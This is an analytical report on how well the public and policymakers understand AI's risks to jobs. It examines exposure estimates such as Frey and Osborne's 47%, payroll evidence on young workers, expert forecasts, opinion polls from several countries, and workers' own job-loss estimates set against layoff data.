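# What the Public and Policymakers Know About AI's Risks to Jobs, and How They Were Told

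## What the risks to jobs are, and what counts as understanding them

Artificial intelligence (AI) can do a growing share of office work, such as drafting text, writing software, answering customers and checking documents. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, company heads, politicians, economists and podcast hosts have warned that AI could put many people out of work. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said in May 2025 that it could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years. Some who give these warnings also complain that neither the public nor lawmakers understand what is coming. Whether that complaint is fair depends on what there is to understand, which is partly present fact and partly a forecast on which specialists disagree.

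Labour risks are the possible harms to workers from AI. They include job loss, fewer entry-level openings, lower pay and worse working conditions. Public debate is mostly about the first two.

### How AI affects work

Economists tend to start from tasks. In *AI and the American Workforce*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, the labour economist Palagashvili (2026) described a job as a bundle of tasks, some of which a machine may take over while the job survives. The effect on employment depends on which tasks go, how the remaining ones fit together, and whether cheaper output brings in more customers. A translation agency whose software halves the time per page might dismiss half its translators, or it might cut its prices and win enough new work to keep them all. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury, describes the same two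 opposing effects for a whole economy and leaves the net effect open.

So far, firms report using AI mainly to help staff. Palagashvili cited a 2026 study by Kathryn Bonney and colleagues in which 44% of firms used AI to assist workers, 10% to replace tasks and 11% to create new ones. More than 95% of the firms using AI reported no change in total employment.

A firm can also shrink its workforce without dismissing anyone. If AI does the routine drafting that once went to new graduates, the firm can leave junior posts unfilled while its senior staff use the same tools to get more done. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) suggest that beginners might suffer first because AI is good at reproducing codified knowledge, which can be taught through textbooks and written procedures. Most of what a newcomer brings is knowledge of this kind, while experienced staff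 also have tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice.

Displacement means that a worker loses a job, or an opening disappears, because AI does the work. Exposure, by contrast, is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Researchers usually estimate it by rating each task on a list. Workers in an occupation with a high score could lose their jobs in large numbers, earn more, or see no change if employers never adopt the tools.

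### The 47% estimate

People confused exposure with displacement long before ChatGPT. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) put 47% of US employment at high risk of "computerisation", by which they meant automation by computer-controlled equipment. Working with a group of machine-learning researchers, they read the task descriptions of 70 occupations and labelled each occupation 1 if they judged that state-of-the-art equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not. They then took ratings from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, for nine things they considered obstacles to automation, such as manual dexterity, cramped workspaces, originality, negotiation and caring for others. They fitted a statistical model to the ratings and labels of the 70 occupations, and used it to estimate the probability of computerisation for each of 702 occupations. They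 counted every occupation above 0.7 as high risk, and those occupations made up 47% of US employment in 2010.

The figure is therefore the share of workers in occupations above a cut-off, and each probability is the chance that the label "automatable" fits the occupation. Frey and Osborne wrote that they "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They left out wages, the price of equipment, regulation, political resistance and the possibility that automating some tasks frees a worker for others. But other passages in the paper can be read as a forecast of how many jobs will be automated. They wrote that the jobs at risk could be automated "relatively soon, perhaps over the next decade or two", and they expected computers to replace most workers in transport and logistics.

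Frey and Osborne's 47% estimate became widely known. According to the New Statesman, Barack Obama's Council of Economic Advisers and the Bank of England both adopted their method, and an architect of Finland's basic-income trial cited their study. Axios' *Expert doubles down* called the estimate a "famous 47% forecast". *Oops* (2022), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, treats it as the share of jobs that technology would probably eliminate within 20 years, and counters that the US economy had added 16 million jobs since 2013. But Frey and Osborne had expressly declined to predict how many jobs would be eliminated. ITIF's more telling check compared their risk scores with what happened to each occupation up to 2021, and found a weak correlation of 0.26. Employment of insurance underwriters, at the top of the risk ranking, grew by 16.4%,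 while that of recreational therapists, at the bottom, fell by 8.9%.

The 47% is disputed even as a measure of exposure. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, adapted the same approach but used survey data on the tasks that individual workers perform, and arrived at 9% for the United States. They argued that most of the difference arose because people in supposedly high-risk occupations also do things that are hard to automate, such as dealing with others face to face. Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, objected that the 9% model took workers' sex, education and income as inputs, which would make a taxi driver with a doctorate appear safer from self-driving cars than one without. They also pointed out that firms simplify work to suit new machines, so today's variety of tasks may offer little protection.

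Neither side treated its estimate as a count of future job losses. Arntz and colleagues warned against doing so even with their own much lower figure, because firms adopt technology slowly, workers switch to other tasks, and new technology creates demand for other labour. Osborne and Frey offered a comparison with farming, which employed over 40% of the workforce in 1900 and now employs less than 2%. A good estimate of exposure in 1900 might have shown that farm jobs were exposed, but not how long the change would take or where the farmers' grandchildren would work.

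### The labour market in late 2026

There is no sign of mass unemployment. *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, December 2026) put the US unemployment rate at 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000 that month. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) reported that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs from May 2023 through October 2026 that companies themselves attributed to AI, or about 5,000 a month. This count may overstate AI's effect on jobs, because companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or understate it, because the count omits jobs that companies never open because of AI.

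Payroll records can pick up missing openings. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from ADP, a payroll company, covering between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month up to June 2026. Total employment in their sample had grown by about 6% since November 2022, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so they too found no widespread displacement. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs in 2022, there were 89 in 2026, which is 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if those jobs had grown as fast as the others. This much-quoted 19% gap does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs, and most of it came from reduced hiring.

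The gap had been 15% in July 2025 by the same measure. It continued to widen long after interest rates peaked, it appears mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and there is no comparable gap among experienced workers in the same occupations. These patterns are consistent with an effect of AI. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and note that the gap shrinks when they control for the education that occupations require, that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and that national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP sample does.

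Other economists make these points more forcefully. Palagashvili noted that job postings in the most exposed occupations peaked in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and that prospects have also worsened for young people in groups with little exposure. Payroll records also miss people who start working for themselves, and solo self-employment in the ten most exposed occupations rose by 20% between 2022–2023 and 2025. HRD's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs* describes a May 2026 working paper that suggests hybrid work, rather than AI, may be responsible. However, the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found persists when they control for remote work.

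Findings from other countries are mixed. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites further studies that found weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the drop at 75,000 contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts also ended, and total employment at firms that used AI heavily did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere.

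Canadian researchers are more doubtful. The Statistics Canada study *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) found that, up to December 2025, employment had generally grown regardless of how exposed an occupation was to AI. It could not separate the effects of AI from those of the pandemic's aftermath, rapid demographic change and the trade dispute with the United States. A later study by the agency looked at young people and did not find AI to be the most likely main cause of the decline in their hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (November 2026). Norway should be a good place to look for an effect, because 35% of its workers used generative AI on the job in 2025, against an EU average of 15%. Researchers there tried three methods and found no evidence that AI had made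 young workers particularly vulnerable, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *AI Is Not Displacing Young Job Seekers Yet* (2026).

A well-informed person in December 2026 could therefore say with some confidence that AI had not reduced overall employment, and that young Americans were finding it harder to get into occupations exposed to AI. It was still unclear how much of that difficulty AI had caused.

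### What specialists expect

Disagreement about the future is wider. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting. One question concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined it as a commercially available system that can outdo a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

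The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming it arrives this century, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters' median was 2047. Because these dates assume arrival this century, an expert who held both median views would give AGI about a 40% chance of existing by 2050. The dates also forecast only when the capability will exist. Employers might adopt it slowly, and much displacement could happen well before any system met so demanding a definition.

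A median doesn't show how much forecasts vary. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the same panel, found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Most of the forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were predicting. A voter who doubts those predictions may simply be siding with the larger group of specialists.

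### Worry, knowledge, calibration and salience

People who claim that the public does not understand the risk often cite a poll about worry. Worry is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to anything else, including awareness, which means having heard of a risk and regarding it as real. According to DG Trésor, 62% of French respondents to a 2025 survey said that AI puts jobs at risk, but some of them may not have been worried about it.

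Factual knowledge concerns questions that already have an answer, such as what the 47% figure measures or whether unemployment has risen. Even these answers can depend heavily on wording. In November 2025 the US Census Bureau stopped asking firms about AI used in producing goods or services and began asking about AI used in any business function. Palagashvili told the senators that reported use went from 10% to 17%. Either number would have to count as correct in a quiz about how many firms use AI.

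Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the event happens. Suppose that 1,000 workers each put their chance of losing their job within a year at 10%. If about 100 of them lose it, the group was well calibrated. If only 20 do, the group was too pessimistic. One worker's outcome can't show whether that worker's estimate was right, so researchers who test workers' estimates of their own risk need many estimates and have to wait to see who loses their job. Even a well-calibrated group may not know whose jobs are in danger, because all 1,000 workers could have simply given the average.

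Salience is how high an issue ranks among the things that people or politicians attend to. It can be low even when concern or knowledge is high. A person can express alarm about AI whenever a pollster asks about it and still vote on prices or immigration. A labour economist may know the payroll evidence thoroughly but worry little and rank housing costs higher.

Nobody knows how AI will affect jobs in 2035, so a quiz cannot mark predictions about it right or wrong today. Even the eventual outcome will not fully settle the matter, because a single outcome cannot show that a 30% chance of mass displacement was a mistake. A quiz can test whether people know the present facts, whether they mistake exposure to AI for a forecast of job loss, and whether they realise that specialists disagree. It can also test whether their probabilities are consistent, since the chance they give an event by 2030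 should never exceed the chance they give the same event by 2040.

Short-range forecasts can be checked against events. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest software task that an AI model would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The starting point in April was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR, which runs the benchmark, put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, already above the public's forecast for the end of the year and close to the experts'. A single question proves little, but this result is a reason not to rate laypeople's understanding lower merely because they disagree with a panel of specialists.

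Many people who want a better-informed public hope that voters will then make politicians act. This depends on accountability, meaning that voters learn what officials did about a problem and reward or punish them for it. Voters have to come across information about the risk, believe it, and care enough to weigh it against other issues when they vote. They also have to find out what their own representative did and have another candidate they could vote for. The representative has to notice the concern and expect to gain or lose votes because of it, and a legislature must be able to pass a measure that would help. If any of these conditions is not met, informing the public will not produce a policy. Officials can also act without pressure from voters, in response to expert testimony or lobbying, so a new law on AI and jobs is weak evidence that the public demanded one.

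## What opinion polls show about AI and jobs, 2021 to 2026

Pollsters have asked about AI and work many times since 2021, and in 2026 alone the share of people who give the pessimistic answer ranges from 18% to 79%. Most of this range comes from differences in the questions. Some pollsters ask about jobs in the whole country and others about the respondent's own job, and some ask whether people are worried while others ask what they expect to happen. Politicians can therefore find a poll to support the claim that voters are alarmed or the claim that they are calm.

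### Expectations for the country

General unease about AI rose quickly in 2023 and then levelled off. Pew Research Center (2026), a US polling organisation, has asked American adults since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who said it did was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in mid-December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT came out. It had reached 52% by August 2023 and was 52% again in June 2026.

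In a June 2026 Pew survey of 3,488 adults, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, 5% expected more, 10% expected little difference and 14% were not sure. The share expecting fewer jobs was up from 64% in August 2024. The 2026 sample had a margin of error of 1.8 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the rise.

Pew did not ask how many fewer jobs people expected, so the 71% includes both people who expect a mild decline by the 2040s and people who expect mass unemployment.

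A second poll, which Gallup runs with Bentley University, had a similar result. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025.

People who expect fewer jobs do not necessarily expect a weaker economy. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported on an online poll of more than 7,300 adults in October 2026 by the research firm CivicScience and the news site Axios. Positive answers outnumbered negative ones by 10 points on whether AI would speed up economic growth, but negative answers led by 30.4 points on whether it would create more jobs. These balances cannot be compared directly with Pew's percentages, because a balance of about −30 could come from 60% negative and 30% positive answers, or from 40% negative and 10% positive, with everyone else neutral. Both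 questions were about the whole economy, although Berkowitz interpreted the difference between the two scores as a gap between AI's expected collective and individual effects. Growth with little hiring is a coherent forecast that some economists also make.

### From the country's jobs to one's own

Far fewer Americans fear for jobs in their own household. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 adults in early June 2026, 53% worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, 37% did not worry about this at all, and 10% were unsure or gave no answer (Reuters, *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*, 2026).

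The numbers are lower still when polls ask people about their own jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year earlier. For that poll, Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults by telephone in August, including 507 workers. In February, Gallup had asked 23,717 workers how likely it was that their current job would disappear within five years because of new technology, automation, robots or AI. Only 18% thought this was very or somewhat likely, up from 15% in 2025.

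| Share | Who answered | Whose jobs | Period | What the answer expresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71% | US adults, June 2026 | The country's | 20 years | Expects fewer jobs |
| 53% | US adults, June 2026 | Own or a household member's | None reported | Worry about AI |
| 27% | US workers, August 2026 | Own | "Near future" (2023 wording) | Worry about technology |
| 18% | US workers, February 2026 | Own | Five years | Thinks loss very or somewhat likely |

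The percentage falls as the questions become more personal, but the polls differ in other ways too. The 71% figure measures an expectation about the country, while the 53% figure measures a worry about the respondent's household. The Reuters/Ipsos question behind the 53% figure was open to retired people and students, whereas the Gallup question behind the 27% figure was put only to people in work and asked about technology in general.

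A household may also have more than one worker. If 27% of workers worried about their own job, and every household had two workers whose worries were unrelated, 47% of households would have at least one worried worker. Real households differ, since many have one earner or none and couples tend to share their worries. Even so, households with more than one worker could explain much of the gap between the two polls.

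The last step, from 27% to 18%, has more to do with the difference between worrying about losing a job and expecting to lose it. Gallup (2023) asked workers to answer yes or no to whether they were worried about obsolescence "happening to you, personally, in the near future". A worker who sees a one-in-ten chance of losing a job may well be worried, but would hardly call the loss likely. "Somewhat likely" is also vague, which is why some surveys ask workers for a probability instead.

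For King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), the polling company Opinium questioned 2,000 UK residents aged 16 and over in April 2026, of whom 1,215 were in work. Among those workers, 69% were very or somewhat worried about the economic impact of job losses caused by AI, but only 38% were worried about AI replacing their own job. The same workers answered both questions on the same scale, so the 31-point gap must come from the difference in subject. Among the public as a whole, 69% were also worried about the economic impact, which suggests that Pew's 71% would not have fallen much if only workers had answered.

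The length of the period matters less clearly. Gallup's 79% for the next ten years is higher than Pew's 71% for the next 20, the opposite of what one would expect if longer periods always produced gloomier answers. In a Fox News poll of registered voters in March 2026, about six in ten expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created over five years, but about a third said it was too soon to say. Offering an option like "too soon to say" can change a result a good deal. Leaving out everyone who was unsure or gave no answer raises the share expecting fewer jobs in Pew's poll from 71% to 83%.

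When King's asked the public about AI's main effect on jobs so far, 32% said it was replacing workers. Among the same people, 47% expected this to be its main effect in five years' time. People therefore expect more displacement later, but this comparison is between the present and the future, so it cannot show how answers for five, ten and 20 years would differ.

People can consistently believe that AI will eliminate jobs and that their own job is fairly safe. Suppose every worker believed that AI would eliminate one job in ten, at random. Each would put the risk to their own job at 10%. Pew would then find that 100% of workers expected fewer jobs and 0% thought they were likely to lose their own.

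Some people may still be too quick to see themselves as exceptions. King's asked half of its sample whether AI tools were making people worse at thinking for themselves, and 60% said yes. Only 27% of the other half said yes when asked about their own thinking. Some people in the second group do not use AI tools, which explains part of the difference, but the gap is similar enough to the one on jobs to suggest that the same tendency contributes to both.

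### Workers, students and employers in Britain

King's also surveyed 1,000 university students and 506 senior decision-makers at businesses with more than ten employees. It asked both groups and the public to choose between two statements, that AI would eliminate far more jobs than it created and lead to widespread unemployment, or that it would create at least as many jobs as it eliminated. Among the public, 57% chose the first statement and 17% chose the second. The split was 55% to 33% among students and 37% to 49% among employers.

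Students look almost as pessimistic as the public on one figure and far more optimistic on the other because 26% of the public said "don't know", compared with 12% of students. Among people who chose a side, 77% of the public, 63% of students and 43% of employers expected widespread unemployment.

Students were the most pessimistic about entry-level work, with 62% expecting AI to take more than a quarter of entry-level roles within three years, compared with 44% of the public. King's asked employers about their own organisations, and only 26% expected losses on that scale. Employers may be relying on knowledge of their hiring plans, or they may think their own firms will be spared, as workers do about their own jobs. In the same survey, 59% of employers thought it likely that AI would eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, as Amodei had predicted. The two questions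 cover different periods and types of job, so an employer could consistently give both answers, but many evidently expect the cuts to fall mainly on other organisations.

In King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), 22% of employers said they had already made roles redundant or reduced hiring because of AI. The share ranged from 9% of small employers to 29% of large ones.

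People's answers about these forecasts may also be less firm than they look. King's also asked about a World Economic Forum forecast that AI would eliminate around 90 million jobs worldwide within five years but create nearly twice as many. Half of students thought this likely, and 63% thought Amodei's forecast likely, so at least 13% must have accepted both. The forecasts can both be true, since Amodei's covers only entry-level office jobs and the other covers all jobs worldwide. But people also tend to find a prediction plausible when a pollster presents it to them, and a poll that included only one of these forecasts would have made students look much more hopeful or much more afraid. The wider public was more selective, with 56% thinking Amodei's forecast likely and 25% the optimistic one.

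### Latin America before and after ChatGPT

Changes in a question's wording can also make opinion appear to shift when it may not have. *Will AI Take My Job?* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) reported that fear of losing work to AI and robots peaked in 2018. It used the answers of 48,403 people in 16 Latin American countries to Latinobarómetro, a regional opinion survey, in 2017, 2018, 2020 and 2023.

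Latinobarómetro asked a different question almost every time. In 2017 it asked whether AI and robots would eliminate more jobs than they created, and about three quarters agreed. In 2018 it asked whether robots would take the respondent's job or a family member's, and about 84% agreed. In 2020 and 2023 it asked whether robots would take the respondent's own job within ten years, and fewer than half agreed.

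Cremaschi and colleagues treated the questions as equivalent in their statistical models, although they acknowledged that mentioning family probably inflated the 2018 result. The change in wording probably also explains most of the drop of more than 35 points between 2018 and 2020, because family was dropped from the question and nothing happened in those years to make robots less threatening. The 2018 data are also odd because no respondents strongly disagreed, while about 12% did in 2020. The safest comparison is between 2020 and 2023, when the wording was nearly the same. Fear rose only slightly between those years, even though ChatGPT came out in that time.

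The 2018 result also doesn't fit the pattern in the American polls, since more people agreed about themselves or their families than had agreed about jobs in general a year earlier. Making a question more personal does not always lower the share of people who agree, especially if the question includes their relatives.

### Age, education and party

Young Americans have changed their minds most. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) breaks down Pew's results by age.

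| Age | Expected fewer jobs, 2024 | Expected fewer jobs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% |
| 65 and over | 58% | 63% |

Gallup's survey with Bentley University recorded a similar rise among adults under 30, from 62% in 2025 to 75% in 2026. Because the rise appears in two independent samples, it is unlikely to be due to chance. By Pew's measure, though, young adults have only caught up with middle-aged people, and in Gallup's survey a higher share of those aged 45 to 59, 84%, expected job losses.

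General concern about AI has risen more among the young. The share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026. Among those aged 50 to 64, it peaked at 59% in 2023 and then fell to 47%. The national figure has stayed at about 52% since 2023, so it doesn't show these opposite changes.

Younger workers were also more likely to fear for their own jobs in 2023, when Gallup found this fear in 28% of workers aged 18 to 34 and 14% of those aged 55 and over. But worry varied little with age in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, perhaps because its question covered the whole household, and older people who feel secure themselves can still worry about a son or daughter at home. In Britain, half of parents with children under 30 told King's they were worried about how AI would affect their child's career.

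The pattern by education is less consistent. According to Gallup, the share of American graduates who worried about their jobs becoming obsolete rose from 8% to 20% between 2021 and 2023, while the share among other workers stayed near 24%. A plausible reason is that ChatGPT could do some of the work that graduates did. In 2026, worry rose among workers both with and without degrees, according to Astro Awani's *Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi* (2026). Reuters found that worry about the household differed little by education.

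Among British graduates, however, 45% worried about AI replacing them, compared with 34% of other workers. In Latin America, less educated people were more fearful. Wording may again explain part of the difference. Latinobarómetro asked about robots, which people associate with factories and warehouses, while King's asked specifically about AI, which does more office work. Gallup asked about technology of any kind.

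Graduates are also more hopeful. In Britain, 41% of them were excited about AI making their own job easier or more interesting, against 28% of other workers. Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact* (2026) reports a June poll for the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative, in which nearly half of graduate workers believed AI would help them and improve their job, compared with one in five of those with a high school education or less. People whose tasks AI can do have reason both to fear it and to find it useful, so the same group can be both more worried and more hopeful than others.

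A party divide seems to have opened in the United States. In 2023 Gallup found that 21% of both Republican and Democratic workers were worried about their jobs becoming obsolete, although each group numbered fewer than 130. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of June 2026, 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans worried about their household. The two questions are too different to measure how fast the gap grew. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported a wider gap in a September survey on AI in general, with 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considering the risks of AI very serious.

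Some of the anxiety about work in these polls is not about AI. *Concern about finding a job is spiking* (Brown and Rothschild, 2026) reported that 48% of American adults told Pew in early October that they were very concerned about people who want to work being unable to find jobs, up from 27% in July 2022. Half were very concerned about AI's role in the economy. Hiring was weak at the time, and a person who knows a graduate without a job may blame AI, interest rates or both. Such worries closely follow the economy. In response to an older Gallup question, the share of workers afraid of being laid off rose from 15% in 2008 to 31% in 2009 and was back to 15% by 2019.

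### Whether the public misjudges the technology

Some people who call the public uninformed mean that it underrates what AI can do or how fast AI is improving. They have evidence for the second claim. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) compared August surveys of the company's staff and of US adults. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mainly over how fast it would improve.

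Anthropic's staff see new models early, but they also have a stake in the technology, and many chose to work on it because they expect a great deal from it, so their disagreement with the public doesn't prove the public wrong. Past forecasts are a better test. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The public and superforecasters had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but even he predicted that AI models would reach only 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

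The British public also underestimates how much work AI could affect. King's asked people to guess the International Monetary Fund's estimate of the share of UK workers in occupations with tasks that AI could perform or enhance. The median guess was 35%. The IMF's estimate is about 70%, though it measures exposure to AI rather than expected job losses. People did better on what had already happened. Almost half (48%) knew that advertised entry-level vacancies had fallen since 2022, while 9% thought they had risen and 31% did not know.

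These results make it hard to dismiss fear for jobs as a product of hype, because the same public that expects AI to destroy more jobs than it creates has tended to underestimate the technology. The fear does not seem to come from unfamiliarity with AI either. *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* (Makridis, 2026) drew on four waves of Gallup surveys and found that workers who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely as occasional users to fear that their job would be eliminated within five years. This does not show that using AI causes fear, since heavy users may have jobs that are more exposed to AI.

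AI experts are more optimistic than the public about AI's effect on work, even though they expect faster progress. In a Pew comparison published in 2025, 73% of AI experts and 23% of the public thought that AI would have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years, according to The Next Web (2026). The question was about how people work, so the 50-point gap doesn't show that the public is too pessimistic about employment, though it is often read that way. An expert could expect AI to make work more pleasant for people who still have jobs and also expect fewer people to have them.

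Forecasting jobs requires more than knowing the technology well. Todd checked some of the predictions against benchmark scores and company revenue, which depend on what AI systems can do and who buys them. Employment also depends on the choices of employers and their customers, and AI engineers have no obvious advantage over other people in predicting those choices.

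## Workers' estimates of losing their jobs, compared with actual layoffs

Workers may know better than AI engineers whether their own employers are likely to replace them. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, asked US workers how likely they were to lose their jobs to generative AI within two years. The average estimate was 20%. They reported that data on job postings and layoffs showed that "these fears are not borne out". The average does look much too high, but the data they used cannot show that it is.

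### The survey and its results

Hartley and colleagues surveyed 25,146 people in six quarterly waves from December 2024 to March 2026. About 7,500 of them used generative AI at work. In the main question, the researchers asked for the probability, from 0 to 100%, that the respondent would "lose your job due to generative AI in the next two years".

Many of the 25,146 respondents did not get this question. The first wave did not include it, and the next four included it only for people who used generative AI at work. In March 2026, everyone got it except people who had never heard of generative AI, whose survey ended one question earlier. The average for all workers therefore comes from that wave alone.

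People who used AI at work gave an average estimate of 25%, and people who did not gave 18%. Few workers held a view close to these averages. Among non-users, 53% put their chance below 5%, so the other 47% must have averaged about 33% or more for the group to average 18%. Among users, 40% answered below 5% and 10% answered above 50%. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, found a similar pattern in a 2025 survey of 20,262 US workers. Most put the chance that automation or generative AI would displace their current job within five years at 10% or less.

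### What an average of 20% implies

About 160 million people work in the United States, so if workers' 20% average estimate were accurate, 32 million of them would lose their jobs to AI in two years, or 1.3 million a month. Goldman Sachs put the layoffs that companies had attributed to AI by October 2026 at about 5,000 a month. The rate implied by the workers' average is nearly 270 times as high. Companies may well leave out many cases, but even if the true number were 20 times Goldman's, it would be less than a tenth of what the workers' average implies.

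The March 2026 respondents were forecasting the period up to March 2028. If the losses had come evenly, nearly 11 million people would have lost their jobs to AI by the end of November 2026. The unemployment rate that month was 4.0%, which means about 7 million people were out of work for any reason. Some of the 11 million would have found new jobs by then, so the two numbers do not strictly contradict each other, but job losses on that scale would be hard to miss. The 20% estimate could still prove accurate only if AI job losses sped up enormously in the remaining 16 months.

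### Comparing more and less exposed occupations

Hartley and colleagues tested the fears differently, by checking whether occupations exposed to AI had done worse than others since the release of ChatGPT. They used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that after November 2022, job postings fell by 10% for paralegals and 4% for roofers. A general slowdown might explain a 4% fall in both, which leaves six percentage points that could be due to AI.

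They extended this comparison to 85 groups of occupations. Each group had an exposure score, based on the share of its tasks that a language model could help people do in half the time or less without loss of quality. For each group they also had monthly counts of job postings and the share of workers who moved from employment into unemployment, or out of the labour force, each month. They then fitted this equation:

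outcome = occupation effect + month effect + β × exposure × after + error

The occupation effect accounts for lasting differences between occupations, such as high turnover among cooks. The month effect removes changes that all occupations shared. "After" is 0 through November 2022 and 1 from December 2022 onward, so β measures how much more the outcome changed in exposed occupations than in others.

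β reflects AI only if exposed and unexposed occupations would otherwise have moved in parallel. Hartley and colleagues saw no sign that rates of job loss had diverged before ChatGPT. But as *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) argues, the prospects of exposed occupations were already getting worse, and a simple before-and-after comparison could blame AI for a decline that began without it.

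To make the results easier to interpret, Hartley and colleagues converted exposure into the share of workers likely to use AI. In occupations where this share was ten percentage points higher, job postings fell by 2.7% relative to other occupations. The share of workers becoming unemployed each month, normally about 1.1%, rose by 0.14 percentage points. Neither result was statistically significant, so estimates of this size could easily arise by chance even if AI had no effect.

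The results were not statistically significant, but the data are compatible both with no effect and with one that most people would call serious. For each ten-point difference in likely AI use, the margins of error excluded a relative fall in postings of more than about 8% and a rise in monthly job loss of more than 0.37 points. Hartley and colleagues took this to rule out "anything close to the substantial displacement" that people feared. It does rule out a collapse of exposed occupations by 2025. But an extra 0.37 points every month for two years would add up to nearly nine job losses per 100 workers, and even the central estimate of 0.14 points would add up to about three.

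One result in their appendix was significant. When they measured exposure with a score from Anthropic, which reflects how people actually use AI, job postings fell by about 11% for each ten-point difference in exposure. Their conclusion states that the results hold under an alternative measure of exposure, which is true of layoffs but not of postings. They distrust the Anthropic score because firms that are already cutting costs may push their staff to use AI. In that case, falling demand would cause AI use, not result from it. This objection is reasonable, but it doesn't show that AI played no part in the fall.

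Other studies that found no effect leave similar room for displacement. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, asked whether such studies could rule out that employers had turned all the time saved by AI into job cuts. Employment would then have fallen by 0.36% for every 1% of working time that people spent using AI. In one comparison that Meng and Chen re-estimated, the data allowed a fall of up to 0.39%, so cuts on that scale could not be ruled out. The calculation depends on several assumptions, including how AI use varies between occupations.

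Workers report that AI saves them between 1.4% and 2.2% of their hours. If employers had turned all of that saved time into job cuts, they would have eliminated about 2 to 3.5 million jobs. That is more than ten times Goldman's count, but about a tenth of the 32 million implied by an average estimate of 20%.

### Whether the fears are "not borne out"

Hartley and colleagues used job-postings data that end in February 2025 and job-loss data that end in November 2025. These data cannot show whether the workers surveyed in March 2026 were right, because those workers were asked about a later period. The data also end before the two-year period was over for the AI users who first answered the question in 2025. The method would also make a recent effect look smaller, because it averages over every month since December 2022, when hardly anyone used AI at work.

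In a thread quoted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution, Hartley put the finding more cautiously, writing that substantial disruption "is not yet visible" (Marginal Revolution's *More optimistic results on AI and job markets* (2026)). According to the paper's conclusion, the data cannot show whether workers are correctly forecasting displacement that has yet to happen or misreading their own experience of AI.

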